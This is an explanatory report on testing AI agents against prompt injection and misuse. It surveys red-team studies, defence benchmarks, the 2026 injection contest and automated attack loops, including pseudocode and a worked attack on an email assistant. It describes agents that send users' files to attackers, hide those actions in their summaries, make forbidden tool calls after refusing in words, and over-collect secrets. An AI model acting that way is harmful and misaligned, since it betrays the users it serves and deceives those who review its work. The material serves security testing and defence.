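The search does not need many resources either. Most of the successful adaptive attacks in Franco's study needed only one or two rounds of rewriting. Anyone could download the attacking model, and no human expert guided it.

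### The AgentDojo exercise

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes an experiment that measured the gap on one agent. The work included a joint red-team exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's NIST, published it under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute.

The experiment used AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich built with four simulated environments called Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking. In each test, called a "hijacking scenario", the agent encounters an indirect prompt injection while doing a legitimate task for a user. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

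The agent ran on the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. At the time, that model was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, and much better than the previous version. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time.

The red team then used a random subset of the user tasks in Workspace to develop new attacks against this particular model. It tested the new attacks on Workspace tasks it had held back, and the strongest succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

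The result is convincing because the team held tasks back. If it had measured success on the tasks it had practised on, the 81 per cent might have reflected tricks that suited only those tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the team hadn't used to develop them, so a real attacker might succeed without knowing much about the victim's setup. CAISI reports how often the team's best attack succeeded, but not how many hours or queries the team needed to find it.

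CAISI also added attacks that AgentDojo hadn't covered, such as making the agent run an unknown program, send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a suspicious link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied. On five selected attacker tasks, the average success rate was 57 per cent, and repeated attempts raised it. But success varied widely between the tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. CAISI warns that a rare success at stealing data may matter more than frequent success at sending harmless emails.

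The U.S. AI Safety Institute published its version of the AgentDojo benchmark as *AgentDojo-Inspect*, fixing bugs and removing some poor tasks. AgentDojo's maintainers have since adopted most of the fixes and the new tasks on large-scale data theft.

### How the gap varies between defences

In a June 2026 study, He and colleagues measured the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for seven defences against prompt injection. They first ran five existing fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases, then six adaptive methods on 40 cases. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack of each kind when the agent used Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

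| Defence | How it works | Strongest fixed attack | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Sandwiching | Puts trusted reminders around outside text | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies outside text as clean or injected | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | Classifies outside text as clean or injected | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a hidden test | 33.6% | 50.0% |
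| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with those in a second, masked run | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in outside text | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| **Average** | | **21.7%** | **41.8%** |

The gap varies widely between defences. Sandwiching barely changed, while PIGuard went from being one of the three best defences to failing against half of the attacks. A developer choosing between the two based on the fixed attacks would have picked PIGuard. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the average rise in attack success was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points, and sandwiching didn't get worse.

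The two columns come from different sets of cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so He and colleagues used only 40 cases, all chosen because the undefended model had already proved vulnerable in them. That choice probably explains part of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since PIGuard's rate grew almost ninefold. With 40 cases, each success also moves the rate by 2.5 points, so small differences in the last column mean little. He and colleagues were also proposing their own defence, which kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10 per cent. Still, the overall pattern agrees with *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks.

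Adaptive attacks vary widely in strength. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that a fixed attack succeeded against the MetaSecAlign defence on 28.9 per cent of examples, a basic adaptive attack on only 5.5 per cent, and PISmith, which trains an attacking model against the defence, on 94.0 per cent. When He and colleagues ran PISmith against MetaSecAlign with a limit of 80 queries per case, it succeeded on only 12.5 per cent. The test cases also differed, so the query limit may not explain the whole difference. But a low success rate for an adaptive attack means little unless the tester reports how hard the attacker tried. The new defence in *SecOPD* held a PISmith attacker trained against it to 9.0 per cent, so a defence that does well against fixed attacks can also do well against a strong adaptive one.

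Fixed tests can also rank two defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods, ACT and BCT, on several models. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better against the fixed attacks, but against an attacker trained on each defended model, it failed 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.0 per cent for ACT.

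### Private and renewable test sets

Benchmark makers know that fixed test sets become less useful over time. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, scored 26 popular benchmarks from 0 to 100 on how well they guard against this. Twenty scored 11 or less, mainly because their data are public. Academic researchers publish data so that others can check and build on their work, but developers can then train on it, deliberately or by accident. AILuminate, MLCommons's general safety benchmark, scored highest with 75, followed by the private version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test with 52. Both keep test data secret. The scores rest on expert judgement, and some of the people who produced them had also worked on AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues also checked whether models took longer to master benchmarks with higher scores, but they compared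 only seven, too few to settle the question.

Another answer is to make new sets easier to produce. Zhang and colleagues took 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, an older public benchmark, and ran existing attack methods against four small open models to generate a large pool of prompts. They then kept the prompts that had worked against the most models. On models not used in the selection, their most effective set succeeded 81.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 18.4 per cent for HarmBench's own prompts. When the set becomes outdated, its makers can repeat the process with newer attacks and models.

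The most effective set covered only 77.5 per cent of the original goals and was slightly worse than HarmBench at distinguishing between models, although other ways of choosing prompts reduced these problems. More importantly, nobody revises the prompts for the model under test, so the score is still an average over a fixed set, though a newer and stronger one.

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, released in October 2026, is renewed regularly. Maple and colleagues keep the attack prompts private so that developers can't train on them, but let approved reviewers inspect the evidence under controlled conditions. Across all categories, unsafe replies rose from 11.08 per cent for plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark uses only known kinds of attack, sends each prompt once without revising it, and doesn't test agents or tools. Its automated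 judge also makes many mistakes.

Replacing the prompts also makes it harder to compare results over time, which is what makes fixed sets useful. In version 0.5 of the benchmark, attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies by 19.8 percentage points, and in version 1.0 by 7.57. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. To track progress, a developer would have to run the old and new sets on the same models, which is possible only if the makers keep the old set in use for a while.

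## What can checking behaviour against a policy not show?

A score on a set of test prompts depends on a written rule about which replies count as failures. Filters and audits also depend on written rules. People call all three policy checking, but a pass means something different in each.

### Text, filters and paperwork

In a safety benchmark, evaluators judge a model's text against a content policy. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025), for example, reports tests in which another model graded whether Grok refused requests it should refuse, with and without jailbreaks added. A good score shows only how the model replied to those requests.

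A filter applies a rule while the product is running. It may block a prompt, remove part of a reply or stop a tool call. A working filter stops inputs and actions that match the rule, but a harmful one that doesn't match passes without a warning. The filter's effectiveness also depends on what it inspects. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) notes that systems typically authorise a tool call by the caller's identity and the tool's name. The system it proposes also inspects the call's contents, so it would stop an agent from putting someone's social security number into a support ticket, even if the user is allowed to create tickets.

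An auditor confirms that required documents and controls exist. For the email assistant, these might include a policy on personal data, a record of who approved the release and a restriction on outgoing links. Finding them all is useful evidence about how the company is run, but it doesn't show that the link restriction stops an attack.

Superhuman, a commercial email assistant, had a restriction of this kind. According to *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security company PromptArmor, the app could contact only approved web addresses but, as with EchoLeak, the stolen data left through one of them, in this case Google Docs, where anyone can set up a form. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, text in one message made the assistant send the contents of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's form. An auditor who checked whether the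 app restricted outgoing requests would have correctly found that it did, even though an attacker could still steal data. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 5 December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features three days later.

### One leak under three checks

Suppose the email assistant's user asks it to summarise the morning's mail and answer anything routine. A stranger who claims to work for the company's accountants has sent a message asking for the salary file and telling the assistant to leave the message out of its summary. The assistant sends the file and leaves the message out. The table shows the results three checks would give for each step.

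| Step | Text classifier | Permission rule | Recipient check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the new mail | Courteous business messages: pass | Reading mail is allowed: pass | Nothing leaves: pass |
| It opens the salary file | No reply to judge | Opening files is allowed: pass | Nothing leaves: pass |
| It sends the stranger the file with a polite note | Harmless sentence: pass | Sending mail is allowed: pass | The stranger has no right to read the file: **fail** |
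| It gives the user a summary | Accurate, friendly text: pass | No tool call | Only the user receives it: pass |

The classifier and the permission rule both work correctly here. The harm comes from pairing this file with this recipient, and neither check compares the two.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states the recipient check as an exact rule. Every piece of data carries a label listing the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result's label keeps only the names that appear on both lists. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a summary of the two. The agent may send data only if every recipient is on the data's list, or if it decided to send the data before reading any untrusted material. The second condition lets a user order the agent to send a file to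 someone new.

The rule depends on accurate labels and on identifying the actual recipient. A check of the web address alone would have approved Superhuman's leak, because the address belonged to Google. Such rules can also block legitimate work. In earlier tests on AgentDojo, agents under such rules completed up to 30 per cent fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues argue the comparison was unfair, because the restricted agents could never ask a person for approval, while the unrestricted ones effectively had approval for everything.

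### Why one fixed rule won't do

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sapien* why it is hard for a developer to tighten the permission rule for a general assistant. Sending money is right when the user has asked for a refund to last week's payer, but it is theft when the user has only asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule about sending money must either allow the theft or block the refund.

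In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) showed the same problem in a small experiment. They gave an agent 20 tasks involving files and email, and planted a message asking its reader to forward all mail about urgent security vulnerabilities. Forwarding was appropriate if the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, but not if the user had asked it to sort the mail. With no rules, the agent forwarded mail in both situations and completed 14 tasks on average. A fixed rule that allowed everything except deletion didn't stop the forwarding. A fixed rule against all changes stopped it, but the agent then completed no tasks. In their own system, a model wrote new rules for each task, using only the user's request and trusted information. These rules blocked the inappropriate forwarding, and the agent completed 12 tasks.

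Tiffany and colleagues go further and let the rules depend on what the agent has already done. For the refund, the agent must first read the list of transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount on that list. The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and worked out which attacks the rules would still permit. The rules excluded 93–95 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85 per cent on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. So even rules written for the specific task permitted some harmful actions, especially when the task was long.

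### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Safety tests still focus on text. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a new safety index on 1 December, lists malicious tool calls under "future scope". A model can refuse a request in words and still carry it out with its tools, so a good record of refusals is weaker evidence about an agent than it might seem.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models make forbidden tool calls even when they refuse the request in text. They gave six models current in February 2026 simulated tools in fields such as finance and education, made forbidden requests, and recorded the final replies and tool calls. In one case, the model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while it queried patient records and exported a document. Even when system prompts stressed safety, the researchers found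 219 cases in which a model refused in text but made a forbidden call. When prompts encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made forbidden calls in 211 of the 266 cases in which it refused in text, or 79 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7 per cent. GPT-5.2 sometimes blanked out personal details in its reply but included the real ones in the tool call.

Some of these models may have made the call first and refused after seeing what it returned, so the cases may not all show a model acting against its stated decision. The data would have reached the tool either way. Blocking the forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data into replies for all six models, but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted the calls.

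*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models by making each request once in a plain chat and again in a separate run with tools available. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 per cent led to an unsafe tool call in the second run, depending on the model. The second version of each request also named specific tools, and this change in wording may account for part of the difference between the runs. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, in large part because it rarely used tools. It called one for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

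An agent may also have a good reason to see data that it isn't allowed to pass on. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models an invented customer's age, gender, income and occupation, and asked them to prepare a product offer. An untrusted memo claimed that the offer form required these details. The instructions restricted the use of the details in 90 sessions, and the models entered protected details in the form in 40 of those sessions. Under the strictest instructions, two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing, while three Claude models disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 sessions. There were too few sessions per model to rank the models reliably. The final reply may not mention the disclosure, so a check on replies could miss it.

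### The 2026 prompt injection competition

The largest body of evidence on hidden actions comes from a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, of which 8,648 succeeded. Gray Swan, a security company that sells red-teaming tools, ran the contest with US and UK government institutes and several AI developers. Prizes totalled $40,000.

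The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or online shopping, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through its screen. Each participant saw a conversation in which an agent was about to read outside material, and wrote the text for one gap in that material. The participant then watched how the agent responded, revised the text if necessary, and submitted promising attacks for judging. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model scored the final reply, mainly on whether it concealed the attack from the user. In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks to succeed. Seven scenarios used only the check on actions, and two used only the check on the reply.

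In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent mail. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the summary looks normal and the user misses the deadline. The recipient check wouldn't catch this, because the attack doesn't send data anywhere.

Every model failed on some attempts, with participants' success rate per attempt ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates are much higher when counted by scenario. Excluding four pilot scenarios, participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They also kept succeeding against each model at a roughly constant rate.

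The agents' final replies often concealed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply met the judge's criteria for concealment in about 53 per cent of those cases. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action far less often, and its reply met the criteria in about 24 per cent of those cases. A reviewer who read only the replies would have missed a good share of the harmful actions by either model. However, participants were trying to make the agents conceal their actions, so the figures don't measure how often an agent would hide a mistake on its own.

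All 13 models date from 2025, and most now have successors. They are Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and Nova 2 Lite, and the open-weight models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 VL 235B and SecAlign 70B.

The rates don't carry over directly to products. Unlike most real attackers, participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their default filters, so the contest didn't test those. But participants had only one message in which to compromise the agent. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) argues that even 0.5 per cent is serious, because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. Most of those inputs won't be attacks, though, so multiplying the rate by the number of daily inputs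 would exaggerate the danger. The 13 scenarios in which Opus 4.5 failed are a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

### Attacks that work on several models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on a strong model usually worked on weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded 0 per cent of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1 per cent on Sonnet 4.5. One template for telling the agent that it is inside a simulation with a control panel worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

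CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The contest may have strengthened the pattern, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another. The sample from Opus 4.5 is also small. Still, an attacker who can't experiment on a company's own agent may benefit from practising on a different, robust model. Newer models can also resist old attacks better. The full set succeeded 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro.

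### When the words are the harm

For some misuse, text is the right thing to check because the reply itself is harmful, as when a chatbot explains how to prepare an attack. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of models' replies gave meaningful help to users preparing terrorist activity.

Cybersecurity is harder, because defenders and criminals ask for the same things. Anthropic wrote, in explaining the safeguards on its Fable 5 model, that legitimate work such as penetration testing differs from crime in who does it and with what authorisation. A model can rarely verify either, and Anthropic said it expected to block the riskiest of these activities until it could limit them to trusted users.

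*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how a careful policy test can deal with this. Scale AI, the authors' company, ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models in September 2026. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A reply counted as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, violated the policy on 44 per cent of the prompts. Every closed model stayed under 16 per cent, and the best two stayed under 1 per cent.

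In Scale's wider scoring method, graders first rate what the user asked for, without looking at the reply, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent question look malicious. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. Together, the ratings determine how serious the finding is. Providing a working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target.

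Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. Scale's testers write one topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Without such a check, a model could get a violation rate of zero by refusing every question about security. Artificial Analysis includes harmless requests in its index for the same reason. A tool that only looks for successful attacks would not report a model's refusal to tell a student how a port scanner works.

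### Harms without an attacker

Agents can also do damage when nobody is attacking them. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that an agent with private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders can cause harm just by following its task. Tiffany and colleagues cite a browsing agent that couldn't find what it was looking for, so it collected a site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's harmless control tests, DeepSeek V3.2 was asked to check a single setting. It found the setting, then requested the entire configuration, including secrets. A rule specifying which data each task needs would catch this, even if nobody had thought of an attack.

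Other failures involve no forbidden action and no exploit that a tester could demonstrate. For example, Microsoft's red team asked an image generator for pictures of bosses and secretaries. Any fault would lie in the proportions of men and women across many pictures, because a single picture of a male boss is not a fault in itself. Testers can measure those proportions by repeating the prompt, but someone still has to decide whether half the bosses should be women or the pictures should match the actual workforce.

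A poor reply to a user in distress raises a similar problem. Suppose someone tells the email assistant that they can't cope any more, and it offers to reschedule their meetings. The reply is polite, no data has leaked and nobody has tricked the model. A tester could call it a failure only by using guidance for these conversations, such as the Microsoft team's.

Such standards are hard to agree on. Artificial Analysis left bias and manipulation out of the first version of its index because the correct response is a matter of judgement, and left out data privacy because so much depends on context.

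## How does automated exploitation-based testing work?

Exploitation-based testing looks for effects that few people would defend, such as an assistant sending a confidential file to a stranger. People disagree more about what makes a reply harmful. In automated testing, software writes most of the attacks, runs them and records what happens.

The argument for it has four premises:

1. Attackers revise their attacks when they see how a system responds, so tests must do the same.
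2. The harm an AI product can do depends on its tools, data and permissions as well as its model, so testers must attack the whole product.
3. A harmful effect that testers have produced and recorded is better evidence than a suspicious reply.
4. AI products change often, any change can open a new weakness, and only automation can repeat the attacks every time.

Supporters conclude that developers should run automated attacks on the complete product after each change.

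### Who makes the argument

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for adaptive testing. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether anyone can break a defence at all, not how much it would cost.

The full argument comes mainly from companies that sell testing tools or services. Terra Security's *AI Red Teaming* argues for testing the whole product, continuously and for real impact, and invites readers to book a demonstration of Terra's platform. Promptfoo's product page, *Red Teaming for AI Applications*, urges developers to move beyond "canned attacks". In *An Automated Approach to Red Teaming Language Models and AI Applications*, on the community site of the security company Palo Alto Networks, nramanan and sdrolia say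 that traditional security tools cannot detect malicious conversations. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), who work for Dreadnode, say in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that testers spend weeks assembling attacks by hand. Dreadnode sells a platform that automates this work. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), of the IT services company Infosys, say in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that manual red teaming is too slow and costly to repeat often, though testers need to repeat it, especially after a structural change to the application.

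A sales interest doesn't make any of the premises false, but some are stronger than others. CAISI's AgentDojo exercise is good evidence that tests should adapt, but not that software should do the adapting. Nasr and colleagues still consider human red-teamers the best source of attacks tailored to a defence. They think attacks on language models have more in common with ordinary computer security than with attacks on image classifiers. They say simple programs broke the defences of image classifiers far better than any person could, while the best attacks in ordinary computer security have mostly come from human ingenuity, except where the task is a simple search, as in fuzzing.

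There is a strong case for testing the whole product, because EchoLeak and the Superhuman leak each required both a model that followed an outsider's instructions and a gap in the software around it. Preferring demonstrated effects is also sound, but Terra goes too far by dismissing any jailbreak without a measurable impact on the system. Some replies are harmful in themselves.

The weakest claim is that only this kind of automation can keep up with change. A computer can also replay a saved set of attacks after every update, with much less computation, since an adaptive attack may need hundreds of attempts for each goal. A developer who updates a product every day may not be able to run that many attempts each time, so the need to test constantly can conflict with the need to test adaptively.

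### The parts of a test

NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes the simplest setup, which has only an attacking model, a target and a judge. This is enough for a chatbot that only outputs text. Testing an agent for harmful effects also requires a threat model that specifies the attacker's goal and a sandbox where those effects can occur safely.

The threat model determines what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate how any change to the input would affect the output. An attacker with intermediate access can send inputs and see the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished output. A stranger who emails the assistant may see even less, since the summary goes to the user.

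Testers often give their attacking program more information than a real attacker would have, such as a log of everything the target did. This speeds up the search for a working attack, and a real attacker might get similar information by practising on their own copy of the product. But testers should report this extra access, because an attack found by checking the log 50 times may be much harder to find without it.

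The attacker is usually a language model that receives the goal and the results of earlier attempts. A model with strong safety training may refuse to act as the attacker. For one of their methods, Nasr and colleagues used a model without safety training.

The sandbox is a copy of the product with invented data and no connection to real people. A mail tool in the sandbox records each message instead of sending it. The testers plant secrets that exist nowhere else, such as a made-up password or customer record, so if one appears outside the system, they know where it came from. The sandbox also logs every tool call. The testers reset the sandbox before each attempt, because an earlier attack may have left a message or changed a setting that would affect the next one.

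### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues found that most adaptive attacks on language models repeat four steps, which they call propose, score, select and update. With a sandbox and an effect check added, the loop looks like this:

```
pool = a few starting attacks
repeat until the budget is spent:
    examples   = some attacks from the pool, with scores and feedback
    candidates = attacker(goal, examples)                  # propose
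    for each candidate:
        reset the sandbox
        log = run the target with the candidate in place
        if the log shows the harmful effect:
            return the candidate and the log
        score, feedback = judge(goal, log)                 # score
    keep the most promising candidates                     # select
    add them to the pool, or retrain the attacker          # update
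return "no attack found within this budget"
```

Scoring is the hardest step to design. In their search attack, Nasr and colleagues had a separate model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, and they gave the attacking model both the rating and a description of what the target had done. They used a scale because a yes-or-no judge would give near misses and hopeless attempts the same "no" until the first success, which would make the search little better than random.

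A program that keeps only the highest-scoring attacks may use its whole budget rewording one idea that doesn't work. Nasr and colleagues grouped earlier attacks by length and by how much they differed from one another, and kept the best in each group. In a few settings, this worked better than a simpler method with a single pool, but they doubt that the choice of algorithm has much effect.

If the loop runs out of budget, the testers know only that this attacker failed in that many attempts. Nasr and colleagues argue more generally that experiments can't prove a defence is robust and can only fail to prove that it is broken.

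### Search, reinforcement learning and gradients

The main forms of the loop differ in what they change from one round to the next.

| Form | What changes each round | Access needed | Example of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The pool of earlier attacks | Finished outputs | Up to 800 queries per case |
| Reinforcement learning | The attacking model's weights | Finished outputs, though probabilities help | 32 sessions of five attempts per case, plus training |
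| Gradient-based | Individual tokens in the attack | The target's weights | 500 steps of 512 queries for one short suffix |

In a search attack, the attacking model reads earlier attempts and writes new ones. Nasr and colleagues built a version that wrote eight at a time. Among the cases in which it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which suggests that running several separate searches would use the budget better than running one long one. Franco's tree search is another attack of this type.

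Some programs also search for the best place to put an attack. *MUZZLE* describes a system for testing agents that browse the web. The system studies a log of what the agent read and did, picks the places where hidden text is most likely to influence the agent, and writes instructions to fit them. When an attack fails, the system revises it using the log of the failed attempt. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that its attacking agent typically needed two to five rounds to succeed in simulated customer-management tasks. No single attack strategy dominated in its experiments, so an attacker that used only one would have missed many successful attacks.

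Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. In each session, the attacker tries up to five prompts and receives the target's response and a score after each one. After a batch of sessions, a training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make the higher-scoring approaches more likely. Against one defence, the attacker failed almost completely at first, then improved quickly once it had found a few prompts that partly worked. The method can work from the target's finished outputs alone, but Nasr and colleagues also used the probability that the target assigned to the text they wanted, which a commercial service may not reveal.

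A gradient-based attack starts with the words the attacker wants the target to produce. It calculates which changes to the prompt's tokens would make those words more likely, swaps some tokens and repeats the calculation. The best-known version needs 256,000 queries to produce a 20-token suffix. The calculation treats text as continuous, so its ideal change may fall between two real tokens and stop working when the program rounds it to one of them. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text. They used a gradient attack on only one of the 12 defences they tested.

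### Proof by effect

Promptfoo's testing tool includes a simple example of proof by effect. According to Promptfoo's *Indirect Web Pwn Strategy*, the tool builds a realistic web page with hidden instructions to send data to an address on Promptfoo's server, then gets the agent to read the page. If the server receives the data, the agent fails the test without a model having to judge its behaviour.

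The test works only for agents that can open web pages, and it depends on Promptfoo's cloud service to record the requests. If the page's tracking codes are missing or damaged, Promptfoo can't track the data. A tester who treats the lack of a recorded request as a pass could then approve an agent that leaked data.

Other effects leave traces inside the sandbox. A program can compare the records before and after an attack to see whether the agent has deleted a message, changed a bank account number or added someone to a private channel. AgentDojo uses checks of this kind, but when Nasr and colleagues ran a public contest on AgentDojo tasks, the automatic check sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle appeals.

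A useful effect check must be specific to the harm. A check that searches for a planted password as an exact string will miss one that the agent has encoded or split between two messages. If the check instead flags any outgoing message containing a contact's address, it will flag messages the user asked for. Testers can catch this second mistake by running the same task without the attack, because if the data still leaves, the attack didn't cause it.

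When the harm is in a reply's wording, there is no effect to check for, so a person or a model has to judge the text. Promptfoo's tool, for example, tracks stolen data on the server but uses a language model to grade whether an agent revealed its system prompt or broke a rule about harmful content.

An attacking program can also learn to exploit its judge. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues tried to make a model print a chosen phrase instead of answering the user's question. Their attacker found that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it. This raised the score but provided little evidence about the defence. For this reason, the researchers manually checked every attack they reported. An effect check offers some protection, because an attacker that has exploited the scoring model still has to extract the planted secret.

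### Three rounds against the email assistant

Suppose the email assistant's developers now require it to ask the user before it writes to a new address. The testers build a sandbox with 40 invented contacts, including a planted one who appears nowhere else. The threat model is a stranger who wants the contact list and can only send email. The test succeeds when the planted contact's details appear in a message to an outside address. Until then, a judge scores each attempt from 1 to 10 for how close it came. All the scores here are invented.

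| Round | Attacker's approach | What the assistant did | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orders it to send the contacts | Warned the user | 1 |
| 1 | Poses as the IT department | Ignored the request | 2 |
| 1 | Poses as a supplier checking an entry | Looked up one contact but sent nothing | 4 |
| 2 | Supplier, more urgent | Warned the user | 2 |
| 2 | Supplier, in two separate messages | Looked up one contact but sent nothing | 4 |
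| 2 | Supplier, checking several entries | Opened the whole list, then asked the user before writing to a new address | 7 |
| 3 | Supplier, asking for a reply to the same message | Replied with the list, including the planted contact | **Effect** |

In the first round, the supplier's request did best, so the attacker built on it. In the second round, an attack nearly succeeded, but the log showed that the approval step had stopped it. The developers had applied that step to new messages but not to replies, so the attacker used a reply in the third round. The program stopped as soon as the planted contact appeared in the outgoing mail.

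A judge that scored only success would have given the first six attempts zero, and the attacker would have had no basis for choosing the supplier over the IT department. A test of the model alone would have missed the gap because the approval step is part of the surrounding software.

The testers then reset the sandbox and repeat the successful attack, since it may have worked by chance. They give the log to the developers, who extend the approval step to replies. Replaying the saved attack shows whether the change blocks it. To look for other successful attacks, the testers have to run the loop again on the repaired assistant.

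### What current tools automate

The main tools differ in how much of this work they do, but the differences are shrinking as each adds features. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026*, published by Agent Security Index and last updated on 9 November, compares ten open-source tools and six commercial platforms. It relies on the projects' own documents and public data, not on its own tests of the tools. NVIDIA and Microsoft have released newer versions of their tools than it lists.

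| Tool | What it mainly automates | What people still do | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Sending known attacks and checking the replies | Choose the target and the probes | Free, version 0.18.0 |
| PyRIT | Building blocks for attacks over one or more turns | Design the campaign, often in code | Free, version 1.2.1 |
| Promptfoo | Writing and running tests for a particular application | Describe the application and choose the risks | Version 0.125.1, owned by OpenAI |
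| Dreadnode | Choosing, combining and running attacks | Set the goals and review the findings | Commercial, sale to CrowdStrike agreed |

garak is closest to a conventional vulnerability scanner. As NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* explains, it has more than 190 probes, each of which sends prompts designed to cause a particular failure. Detectors check the replies, and by default the tool requests five replies to each prompt. Many of the probes replay known attacks, but others now adapt to the target, and the tool can test a complete application as well as a bare model. To call it a replay scanner would therefore be out of date.

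PyRIT, a toolkit from Microsoft's AI red team, began as a framework for people who write their own attack scripts. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT* page, it now also has a command-line scanner and a graphical interface. The toolkit stores conversations and scores in a database and can attack an application through its web page, as a user would. Microsoft also sells a managed version. In November 2025, it released a public preview of new features for its AI Red Teaming Agent, which uses PyRIT to test models and agents.

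Promptfoo is a test suite for applications. The developer writes a configuration file that describes the application and how to reach it, then selects plugins and strategies. A plugin determines which weakness to test, and a strategy determines how to deliver the attack, for example by hiding it in a web page. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins in six categories, which range from data theft to mentions of a competitor's brand. The tool can run whenever developers change their code, like an ordinary software test.

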